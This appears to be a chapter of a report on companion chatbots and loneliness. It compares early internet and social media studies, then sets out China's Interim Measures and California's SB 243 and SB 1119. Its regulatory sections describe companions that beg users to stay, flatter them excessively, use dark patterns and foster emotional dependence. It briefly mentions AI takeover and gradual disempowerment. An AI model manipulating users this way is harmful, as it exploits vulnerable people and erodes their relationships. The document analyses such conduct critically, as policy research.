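One research team continued its work long enough to check its own warning. In 1995 and 1996, Robert Kraut and colleagues at Carnegie Mellon University gave families in Pittsburgh a computer and an internet connection. Software recorded how much each person used the internet, and participants filled in questionnaires before they started and again 12 to 18 months later.

*Internet paradox* (1998) reported the first results, which covered 169 people in 73 households. Heavier internet users talked less with their families, had smaller social circles and became lonelier and more depressed. Kraut's team called this a paradox because people mainly used the internet to communicate, which usually does them good. The New York Times put the study on its front page under the headline "Sad, Lonely World Discovered in Cyberspace", although the average local social circle had shrunk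 only from 24 people to 23.

The study had no comparison group without the internet. The families were also unusually sociable at the start, so their social contact might have fallen anyway. That could explain a drop in the average but does not easily explain why heavier users lost more contact.

The team surveyed the families again in February 1998, two to three years after they first went online. The table shows what was associated with heavier internet use, based on *Internet Evolution and Social Impact* (Kiesler, Kraut and colleagues, 2001).

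| | First 12–18 months | Over two to three years |
|---|---|---|
| Local and distant social circles | Smaller | No overall effect |
| Family communication | Less | No overall effect |
| Loneliness | Higher | Higher at first, then no effect |
| Depressive symptoms | Higher | Higher at first, then lower |
| Stress | Higher | Higher |

The researchers also followed more than 400 people who had recently bought a computer or a television. They tried to run a randomized experiment by offering half of the computer buyers free internet access and paying the other half $225. But after six months, 84% of the households without the offer had gone online anyway, compared with 94% of those with it. Because access differed by only ten percentage points, the difference in outcomes between the two groups would be about a tenth of the true effect. If internet access had raised loneliness by 0.2 standard deviations,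 the measured gap would have been 0.02, far too small for the study to detect.

Kiesler and colleagues therefore had to compare people by how much they chose to use the internet. This time, heavier users gained larger social circles, saw friends and family in person slightly more and were in better moods. They also became more stressed and learned less about local affairs. Television was the only activity at home that people spent less time on overall as they went online.

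*Internet Paradox Revisited* (Kraut, Kiesler and colleagues, 2001) found that heavier internet use went with less loneliness among extraverts and more among introverts, a pattern it calls "rich get richer". This resembles the fear that companion chatbots help people with many friends and harm those with few, though the Character.AI data did not show such a split.

### Why the harm faded

Kiesler and colleagues think the internet itself had changed. The number of Americans with access at home more than quadrupled between 1995 and 1998, so users could reach many more people they already knew. Instant messaging and useful local information also became common. The people who bought computers in 1998 did well within a year, which suggests that experience alone does not explain why the families in the first study recovered.

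Experience may still have helped, as people who had spent their first months exploring chat rooms settled into more useful habits. The original harm may also never have existed. Neither study compared randomly chosen users with non-users, so changes in people's lives could have affected both their internet use and their loneliness.

The first explanation is little reason for reassurance about AI. An internet user in 1997 gained someone to write to whenever a friend went online, but a friend who starts using ChatGPT is no easier to reach and may have less reason to call for advice. Better habits are more likely to develop with AI too, since a student can learn to ask a chatbot for hints instead of answers.

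Kraut also co-wrote *AI Deactivation Reduces Loneliness and Increases Social Interaction*, the trial in which people became slightly less lonely during two weeks without AI. Its discussion section suggests that AI could displace contact between people in more areas of life than earlier technologies did, because it can help with many more tasks.

### Paying people to leave Facebook

The failed experiment in Pittsburgh shows how hard it is to keep a control group away from a popular technology. In *The Welfare Effects of Social Media* (2020), the economists Allcott, Braghieri and colleagues avoided this problem by recruiting Facebook users who were willing to give it up for about $100, and paying a random group of them to do so for the four weeks before the 2018 American midterm elections.

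Those who stopped gained about an hour a day and spent some of it watching television alone and some with family and friends. Their well-being rose by 0.09 standard deviations. They knew less about the news, but their political views were less polarised.

After the experiment, participants used Facebook less and would have accepted less money to give it up again. Allcott and colleagues conclude that the usual measures may overstate what a free service is worth to its users. The same could be true of the estimate that generative AI was worth $97 billion to American consumers, which also rests on what people say they would need to be paid to give it up.

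Two much larger experiments, one on Facebook and one on Instagram, took place before the 2020 election. *The Effect of Deactivating Facebook and Instagram on Users' Emotional State*, by Allcott, Gentzkow and colleagues, found that six weeks without Facebook improved an index of happiness, depression and anxiety by 0.060 standard deviations, compared with one week without it. According to Business Today (2026), this is like 3.8% more people saying they feel happy "often" instead of "sometimes". Leaving Instagram improved the index by 0.041 standard deviations, but Reason (2025) reports that this was no longer statistically significant once the researchers corrected for testing several outcomes.

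Facebook therefore probably did make its users a little less happy, as some critics said, but it did not make the average adult miserable, as others expected. The effect on loneliness in the AI trial was similar in size (0.10).

### The dispute over teenagers and social media

The alarm about social media and teenagers persists. Jonathan Haidt, a social psychologist at New York University, made it famous with *The Anxious Generation* (2024). In *Social media is harming adolescents*, published in the 2026 World Happiness Report, Haidt and Rausch (2026) separate two questions: whether social media is safe for young people now, and whether it helped cause the rise in teenage depression and anxiety that began in many Western countries in the early 2010s.

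Haidt and Rausch's best evidence on safety does not depend on average mood. In an internal survey of Instagram users, 13% of those aged 13 to 15 said they had received unwanted sexual advances in the past week. They also cite a 2023 study led by Leonardo Bursztyn, in which American students wanted an average of $59 to give up TikTok for a month and $47 to give up Instagram. When the researchers asked about a month in which most other students on campus would stop too, the averages fell below zero, meaning that students would have paid to have most students on campus, including themselves, off the apps.

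That result shows a limitation of the Facebook experiments. Someone who leaves while their friends stay also misses the invitations and jokes their friends share there, so the experiments may understate how much better off a group would be if everyone left. But the students were predicting what they would want, and nobody has tested their predictions by removing TikTok from a whole campus.

Critics have their strongest evidence on the historical question. In the *Executive summary* of the same report, Helliwell, Layard and colleagues (2026) note that in much of the world young people's happiness has not fallen relative to adults', even though social media is just as common there. Haidt and Rausch point out that life satisfaction fell among 15-year-olds in 40 of 47 countries and territories between 2015 and 2018. These findings can both be true, because the first compares young people with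 adults and the second compares teenagers in different years. Still, if social media is just as common everywhere, it should not leave young people so much worse off in only some regions, unless something else there makes it more harmful.

Other influences also seem to matter more than social media. In data from 47 countries, moving from a weak to a strong sense of belonging at school was associated with six times the gain in life satisfaction of moving from heavy to light social media use (World Happiness Report, 2026). The Happier Lives Institute (2026) adds that most of the report's evidence is correlational, and that the link with low well-being is strongest for girls and young women who use social media heavily. Unhappiness may also lead girls to spend more time online.

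The two sides disagree partly because a small average can hide serious harm to a few. If one user in ten loses half a standard deviation of well-being and the other nine lose nothing, the average falls by

0.1 × 0.5 = 0.05 standard deviations,

which is close to what the large deactivation experiments found. An average of 0.05 could equally mean that everyone loses a little. Researchers would need to know which users are harmed to choose between a ban for all teenagers and help for the few who need it.

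Expert bodies have not settled the matter. *Translating scientific evidence into effective policies for health and technology requires care* (Lloyd-Hurwitz and Przybylski, 2026) compared three prominent reports on the subject and found that less than 1% of their sources overlapped. Trust has also suffered. In October 2026, court documents showed that Meta had tried to stir up academics against Haidt (boyd, *No one paid me to disagree with Jonathan Haidt*, 2026). boyd, who disagrees with Haidt, says that many of his critics knew nothing about Meta's effort. Another critic, the psychologist Candice Odgers, wrote that Meta had never approached her (*No. I was not paid to critique the Anxious Generation*, 2026).

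Haidt and Rausch ask readers to decide which answer is more likely, as a civil jury does, instead of demanding near-certainty. They argue that a false alarm would do children little harm, since they would only have to wait until 16 to open an account. A similar argument works fairly well for companion chatbots marketed to children. It works less well for AI assistants, because a false alarm could deprive a student of a patient tutor or a tenant of the only legal help available. In a lecture described in MIT's *Personal tech, social media, and the “decline of humanity”* (2026), Haidt nevertheless extended his alarm to AI as a whole, predicting that it would accelerate a worldwide decline in intelligence, happiness and competence.

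### AI as a normal technology

In *AI as Normal Technology* (2025), Princeton computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor make the most careful case that AI will follow the historical pattern. They compare AI to electricity and the internet, which transformed societies over decades. They distinguish between progress in AI methods, the development of useful products, and the much slower process of changing how organisations work. Factories, for example, gained little from electric motors until owners rebuilt them around the new machines, which took decades.

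In their essay, Narayanan and Kapoor say they think headlines about fast adoption are misleading because they count how many people have tried AI, not how much they use it. A 2024 survey found that about 40% of American adults had used generative AI, but that its use took up only 0.5% to 3.5% of working hours. A later guide to the essay added that almost a year after OpenAI released its first reasoning models, fewer than 1% of users tried them on a given day. If adoption is this slow, courts, schools and employers have time to notice problems and respond. Narayanan and Kapoor also expect people to keep control by spending more of their working time directing and checking AI.

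The essay is about how fast institutions change, not what AI can do in a laboratory, so the AI systems that settled open mathematical problems in 2026 do not refute it. Better evidence against it comes from cases where nobody had to reorganise anything. When OpenAI made ChatGPT choose between models automatically in August 2025, the share of free users who used a reasoning model each day rose from under 1% to 7% within days. Google showed AI summaries to people who were already searching, and Stack Overflow lost 99% of its monthly questions in four years. Most of the harms to individuals in the earlier chapters also come from personal use, which can spread without an employer's approval.

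Narayanan and Kapoor write that if AI is a normal technology, slow social harms such as growing inequality, the decline of the free press and the erosion of trust matter far more than an AI takeover. Many people still quote their essay as a reason not to worry. In their later guide they stress that "normal" does not mean harmless or predictable. If their thesis is right, a sudden loss of control is less likely, and so is gradual disempowerment within a few years, but AI could still make people lonelier or less skilled.

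### How far the comparison holds

Earlier technologies give three reasons for caution about alarms. First, early harm may not last. Most of the harm in Kraut's first results had gone two to three years after the families went online, and most AI trials have lasted only weeks. Second, people who use a technology heavily tend to differ from those who don't, which is as much a problem for studies of Character.AI as it was for studies of the early internet. Third, economists who ran large experiments on social media found that the average harm was small, as it seems to be in the French trial of personal conversations with AI.

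However, the internet, the telephone and social media all carry messages between people. Even someone who spends too long on Facebook is mostly looking at what other people have posted. A chatbot writes its own replies, so a person can have a long conversation without anyone else taking part. Television and novels also entertain people without involving anyone they know, but they can't answer a person's questions about how to word an apology or whether to leave a job. A chatbot can, so it can replace the help people give each other. Participants in the AI abstention trial went back to asking other people for that help.

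AI has also spread faster. ChatGPT reached about a tenth of the world's adults in less than three years, while the internet took about a decade after the first websites to reach a tenth of the world's population. The comparison favors ChatGPT because its users already had phones, so it needed no new cables or devices. But such easy adoption also leaves people less time to adapt. In 1995 Kraut could still find families who had never been online and study what happened when they went online. Zhao and colleagues warn that such studies will become increasingly difficult as fewer people remain who don't use AI.

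The history of earlier alarms is least informative about gradual disempowerment. The power loom ruined many handloom weavers, but employers still needed people for other work. Past adaptation depended on that need, so it is a poor guide to a future in which AI does most of the work.

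## Rules for companion chatbots in China and California

China and California have made rules for companion chatbots, although researchers don't yet agree on how much harm the chatbots do. The Chinese rules cover users of every age, and regulators enforce them. California's laws mostly protect children and people at risk of suicide, and they rely more on lawsuits for enforcement.

### China's Interim Measures

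Five Chinese agencies published the Interim Measures for the Administration of AI Anthropomorphic Interactive Services on 10 April 2026, and the rules took effect on 15 July. According to the translation in Geopolitechs' *China Rolls Out Interim Regulations on AI Human-Like Interaction Services* (2026), they cover services that imitate a person's character, way of thinking and style of communication to provide "continuous emotional interaction", such as companionship or emotional support. They exclude customer service, question answering, work assistants, education and research, unless these involve continuous emotional interaction. The December 2025 draft lacked the word "continuous" and could have covered nearly every public chatbot, as Singer and Sheehan (2026) pointed out in *China Is Worried About AI Companions. Here's What It's Doing About Them*.

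Two articles deal with dependence. One forbids providers from catering excessively to users, inducing emotional dependence or addiction, and harming their real relationships. A Japanese translation, City-Yuwa's *人工知能擬人化インタラクティブサービス管理暫定弁法* (2026), presents these as parts of a single offence, so a regulator might have to prove all of them. The other article forbids providers from making it a goal of the service to replace social interaction, control users' psychology or induce addiction. A companion that takes up someone's every evening would not break this rule unless the company intended it to. Few companies would write down such an aim, but an internal target for hours of use might count as evidence of one.

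Providers also have more specific duties:

- They must remind users to watch the time whenever they have used the service for two hours without a break. Latham & Watkins' *China Introduces Rules for AI Companion and Emotional Interaction Services* (2026) limits this duty to users who show signs of dependence, but both translations apply it to everyone.
- They must stop when a user asks to leave, and must not try to keep the conversation going. This would rule out the hurt or frightened messages that some companions send when users try to leave.
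- They must not offer virtual partners or relatives to anyone under 18. Children under 14 need a parent's consent for any other service the Measures cover.
- They must submit a safety assessment before launching a service, and when it reaches 1 million registered users or 100,000 monthly users.

A provider that refuses to correct a violation, or commits a serious one, faces a fine of 10,000 to 100,000 yuan (about $1,500 to $15,000). The fine rises to 100,000 to 200,000 yuan if the violation harms someone's life or health. These sums are trivial for a large technology company. Two other measures are much stronger threats: regulators can order a company to stop providing the service, and app stores must act against apps that break the rules.

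### California's two laws

California's first law, SB 243, dates from October 2025. It defines a companion chatbot as an AI system that gives human-like responses, can meet a user's social needs and can sustain a relationship over several conversations (LegiScan, *Companion chatbots*, 2025). The operator must say that the chatbot is artificial if a reasonable person would otherwise take it for a human. It must also have a procedure for preventing content about suicide and self-harm, and for referring users who express suicidal thoughts to a crisis service. If the operator knows that a user is a minor, it must remind them every three hours to take a break. People injured by a violation can sue for the greater of their actual losses or $1,000 per violation.

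Governor Gavin Newsom signed the second law, SB 1119, on 10 September 2026. It is also called Adam's Law, after Adam Raine, a 16-year-old who died by suicide in 2025 after talking to a chatbot. The final text, in GovBuddy's *SB 1119* (2026), lets operators choose between determining users' ages, mainly from data that app stores and operating systems supply, and giving everyone the protections meant for children.

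Most of those protections start on 1 July 2027. By default, a child will be able to use a companion chatbot for up to one hour at a time and two hours a day, and will receive no notifications from it. The chatbot will generally not remember earlier conversations, though the law allows exceptions for children aged 16 or older. Only a parent with a linked account can change these settings. Operators must also take reasonable measures to prevent a chatbot from expressing romantic interest in a child, claiming to be conscious, flattering the child excessively or encouraging the child to rely on it for emotional support.

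SB 1119 also deletes SB 243's requirement to remind children every three hours to take a break. Most Californian laws take effect on 1 January of the following year, so there may be no requirement for break reminders for children under either law in the first half of 2027.

Public prosecutors can seek up to $5,000 per affected child for a negligent violation and $15,000 for an intentional one. Negligence affecting six children could therefore cost as much as the largest Chinese fine. Children who suffer actual harm can also sue, but emotional harm counts only if it amounts to serious distress. Earlier versions of the bill, which CalMatters (2026) reproduces, also allowed punitive damages and imposed a general duty not to expose minors to unreasonable risk, but legislators removed both provisions.

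Operators must also pay for an independent child safety audit by 1 January 2029 and every two years after that. Companies with annual revenue below $500 million, probably including most makers of dedicated companion apps, are exempt until 2032.

### One dependent adult under each law

A hypothetical 40-year-old woman lives alone and talks to a companion chatbot for four and a half hours every evening. She calls it her husband and has stopped seeing her friends, but she knows it is software.

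| | China | California |
|---|---|---|
| She signs up | She gives her age and may have to name an emergency contact | From 2027, the company checks her age or treats her as a child |
| She talks for four and a half hours | She gets two reminders about the time | She gets no reminder |
| She shows signs of dependence | The company must tell her prominently that the replies come from AI | The company has no duty to act |
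| She tries to leave and the chatbot begs her to stay | The company has broken the rules | The company has broken neither law |
| She says she intends to kill herself | The company must intervene and alert her guardian or emergency contact | The company must refer her to a crisis service |

Neither set of rules would require her to stop or limit her hours. In China she can dismiss both reminders and keep talking. In California she could not sue under SB 243 for becoming dependent, because causing dependence does not violate it. Only children and their parents can bring private suits under SB 1119. She could still sue under other laws, but would have to prove that the chatbot caused her harm.

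If the company decided not to check ages, California would require it to limit her to two hours a day and take steps to stop the chatbot from acting as her husband. A company that sells romance to adults would presumably check ages, so the adults most likely to become dependent are probably the least likely to get these protections.

Xin (2026), in *价值嵌入与程序防御*, attributes the difference to how each country's rules view the user. American law assumes that adults can decide for themselves how close they get to a chatbot, and intervenes only in extreme cases such as suicide. Chinese regulators treat users as vulnerable and their relationships with chatbots as a matter for society. But even the Chinese Measures offer this woman little special protection, because they single out children and old people, and she is neither. Dong and Wang (2026), in *人工智能拟人化互动服务的精准监管及其实现*, criticise the Measures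 for using a single criterion to identify vulnerable groups, and propose that regulators also consider mental condition.

Designs that could keep users talking are common in companion apps. The AI Accountability Lab at Trinity College Dublin counted 276 dark patterns, designs that manipulate people into choices they might not otherwise make, in five popular apps. California's SB 1119 bans certain dark patterns, but only in the features and controls that protect children.

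### What companies did in China

The first visible effect in China was that companies removed products. Tencent withdrew a feature for building custom characters from its Yuanbao assistant in June 2026. ByteDance's Doubao and Alibaba's Qwen said they would do the same by 15 July, and users protested about losing their chat histories, according to ChinaTechNews' *China's AI companion rules force Doubao, Qwen shutdowns* (2026). In September, Sixth Tone's *China's Chatbot Users Are Grieving the Loss of Their AI Partners* (2026) reported that some users felt an "emotional void".

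The rules did not require companies to withdraw companions from adults. Companies may have dropped the features to avoid having to assess their safety and monitor users for dependence. *Chinese LLMs Doubao, Qwen to shut down personalized AI agents* (Ma and Zhang, 2026) quotes an industry observer who suggested that the companies were also cutting investment in products with little commercial potential. Doubao described the change only as a product adjustment.

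The removals also affected people who used the characters to practise a language or write fiction rather than for companionship (China Economic Review's *Chinese AI platforms to remove persona chatbots*, 2026). Doubao's notice directed users to a separate companion app (ChinaTechNews' *ByteDance, Alibaba pull AI companions as Beijing tightens rules*, 2026), so a dependent user could lose one companion and immediately start again with another.

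Shanghai's internet regulator says it removed more than 14,000 user-built chatbots that broke the rules, according to *China's Anthropomorphic-AI Rules and the Removal of Companion Chatbots* (Maynard, 2026). The removals were part of a broader campaign against misuse of AI, so the figure is not a count of chatbots that encouraged dependence.

### Do reminders and time limits work?

None of the trials of companionship described earlier tested a reminder or a time limit. The limits seem high compared with the amount of use researchers have studied. Nobody in the four-week trial by Fang and colleagues averaged half an hour a day, and the French trial required only one conversation a day. If such short use harms people, a reminder after two hours will come too late for most of them. The limits are aimed at very heavy users, and these trials provide little evidence about them.

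Reminders that a chatbot is not human probably give little help to someone who already knows it, such as the woman in the example. They could matter more to people who have come to believe a chatbot is conscious, as some participants in the study of delusional conversations seem to have. A reminder to take a break could also give a conversation the natural ending it lacks.

Companies could cheaply test whether reminders help by showing them to a random half of their users, then comparing how long the two groups talk to the chatbot and how they feel a month later. SB 1119 requires operators to test whether children and parents can find and use the safety features, but that doesn't show whether the features help. Auditors must also describe any tests of whether the safeguards work, but the first audits may not arrive until 2029, and the public will see only summaries.

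### The proposal to stop making them

VanderWeele and his colleagues would go much further. In *Can We Remain Human in the Age of AI?*, VanderWeele argues that developers should "entirely discontinue" relational chatbots, his term for companion chatbots. He accepts that they may relieve loneliness for a while, but he expects them to leave people with less time and motivation to meet others, and to make real friends' patience and sympathy seem disappointing. He would allow chatbots that teach social skills to autistic children or help students practise civil debate, provided they lead users back to other people.

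VanderWeele advises developers rather than drafting a law. If one company followed his advice, its users could switch to a competitor, as Doubao's users could switch to another app. A voluntary halt would therefore work only if nearly every company joined, and the companies that stayed out would have more to gain as more companies stopped.

One objection is that adults may choose their own company. Societies let people become hermits or spend every evening watching television, even when their friends miss them. VanderWeele can answer that companion chatbots also affect people who never use them, by making potential friends harder to find. This is a better reason to intervene than protecting adults from themselves, but nobody has measured the size of the effect, and a small one would not justify taking a product away from everyone.

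A halt would also harm people who benefit, such as those who can no longer leave home. The Chinese Measures encourage companionship services for old people, and the final version dropped the draft's ban on virtual relatives for them. The average harm in the trials was small or absent, which doesn't justify ending companion chatbots for adults. The case for halting romantic companions aimed at children is stronger, because children would lose little by waiting until they are 18.

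Narrower rules, however, raise privacy problems. To treat children differently, a company has to know which users are children. California limits the intrusion by using age brackets supplied by app stores and operating systems, so the chatbot company may not need to see an identity document. Detecting dependence is more intrusive, because the company has to examine how people talk and feel. If 2% of a million users are dependent, software that detects 80% of them but wrongly flags 5% of everyone else would flag 16,000 people correctly and 49,000 wrongly. These errors do little harm if the company only shows a message on the screen, but a similar error about suicide would be much more serious if it led the company to contact a user's family.

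The definitions are also vague. According to Singer and Sheehan, the Chinese legal scholar Hong Yanqing has proposed that an exchange count as emotional interaction if it meets two of three conditions: the system detects the user's emotions, those emotions change its replies, and it follows a structured empathetic style. If an assistant notices frustration and simplifies its explanation of a spreadsheet, it would meet the first two, so the exchange would count. The final Measures add a requirement that the interaction be continuous but do not define "continuous". In July a standards official quoted in Economic Information Daily's *New Regulations on the Administration of Anthropomorphic AI Interaction Services Take Effect* (2026) said that supporting standards still needed work.

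California's definition has a similar problem. It exempts chatbots used only for purposes such as customer service or productivity, but people use ChatGPT for much more than that, so it probably counts as a companion. If so, a 17-year-old who spends two hours getting help with chemistry would reach the daily limit unless a parent changed it. But a narrower definition would miss the many people who seek companionship from assistants.

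Critics disagree about whether the rules should be looser or stricter. An industry group complained that the costs of a companion bill, AB 2023, would fall disproportionately on startups, according to the Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's analysis, *AB 2023*. A children's advocacy institute told the same committee that the bill did not go far enough.

### The harms these rules leave alone

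Both regimes address some of the harm to minors, and China's also addresses dependence among adults. Zhao's trial suggests that ordinary assistants replace contact between adults, but neither regime does much about this. The Chinese Measures exclude work and question-answering tools, and California's duties to adults concern deception and suicide, not reduced contact with other people.

The rules also barely address the loss of skills and judgment. China's ban on using emotional manipulation to push people into unreasonable decisions comes closest to addressing the situational disempowerment that Sharma and colleagues looked for. But in many of the conversations they found, users asked Claude what to text a partner without having been manipulated. If California's daily limit covers ordinary assistants, teenagers will have less time to get chatbots to do their homework, but they could still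 ask for every answer within that time.

Shared knowledge and institutions are harder to protect this way, because both regimes regulate what a company does to its own users. When programmers stop asking questions in public, other people lose the answers they could have read. Acemoglu and colleagues propose garbling, which would deliberately make advice worse for users and is nearly the opposite of consumer protection. A court or university that relies too much on AI is itself the customer and may be satisfied with the product. SB 243 lets people sue if a violation has injured them, but it does not let programmers sue because answers were never posted.
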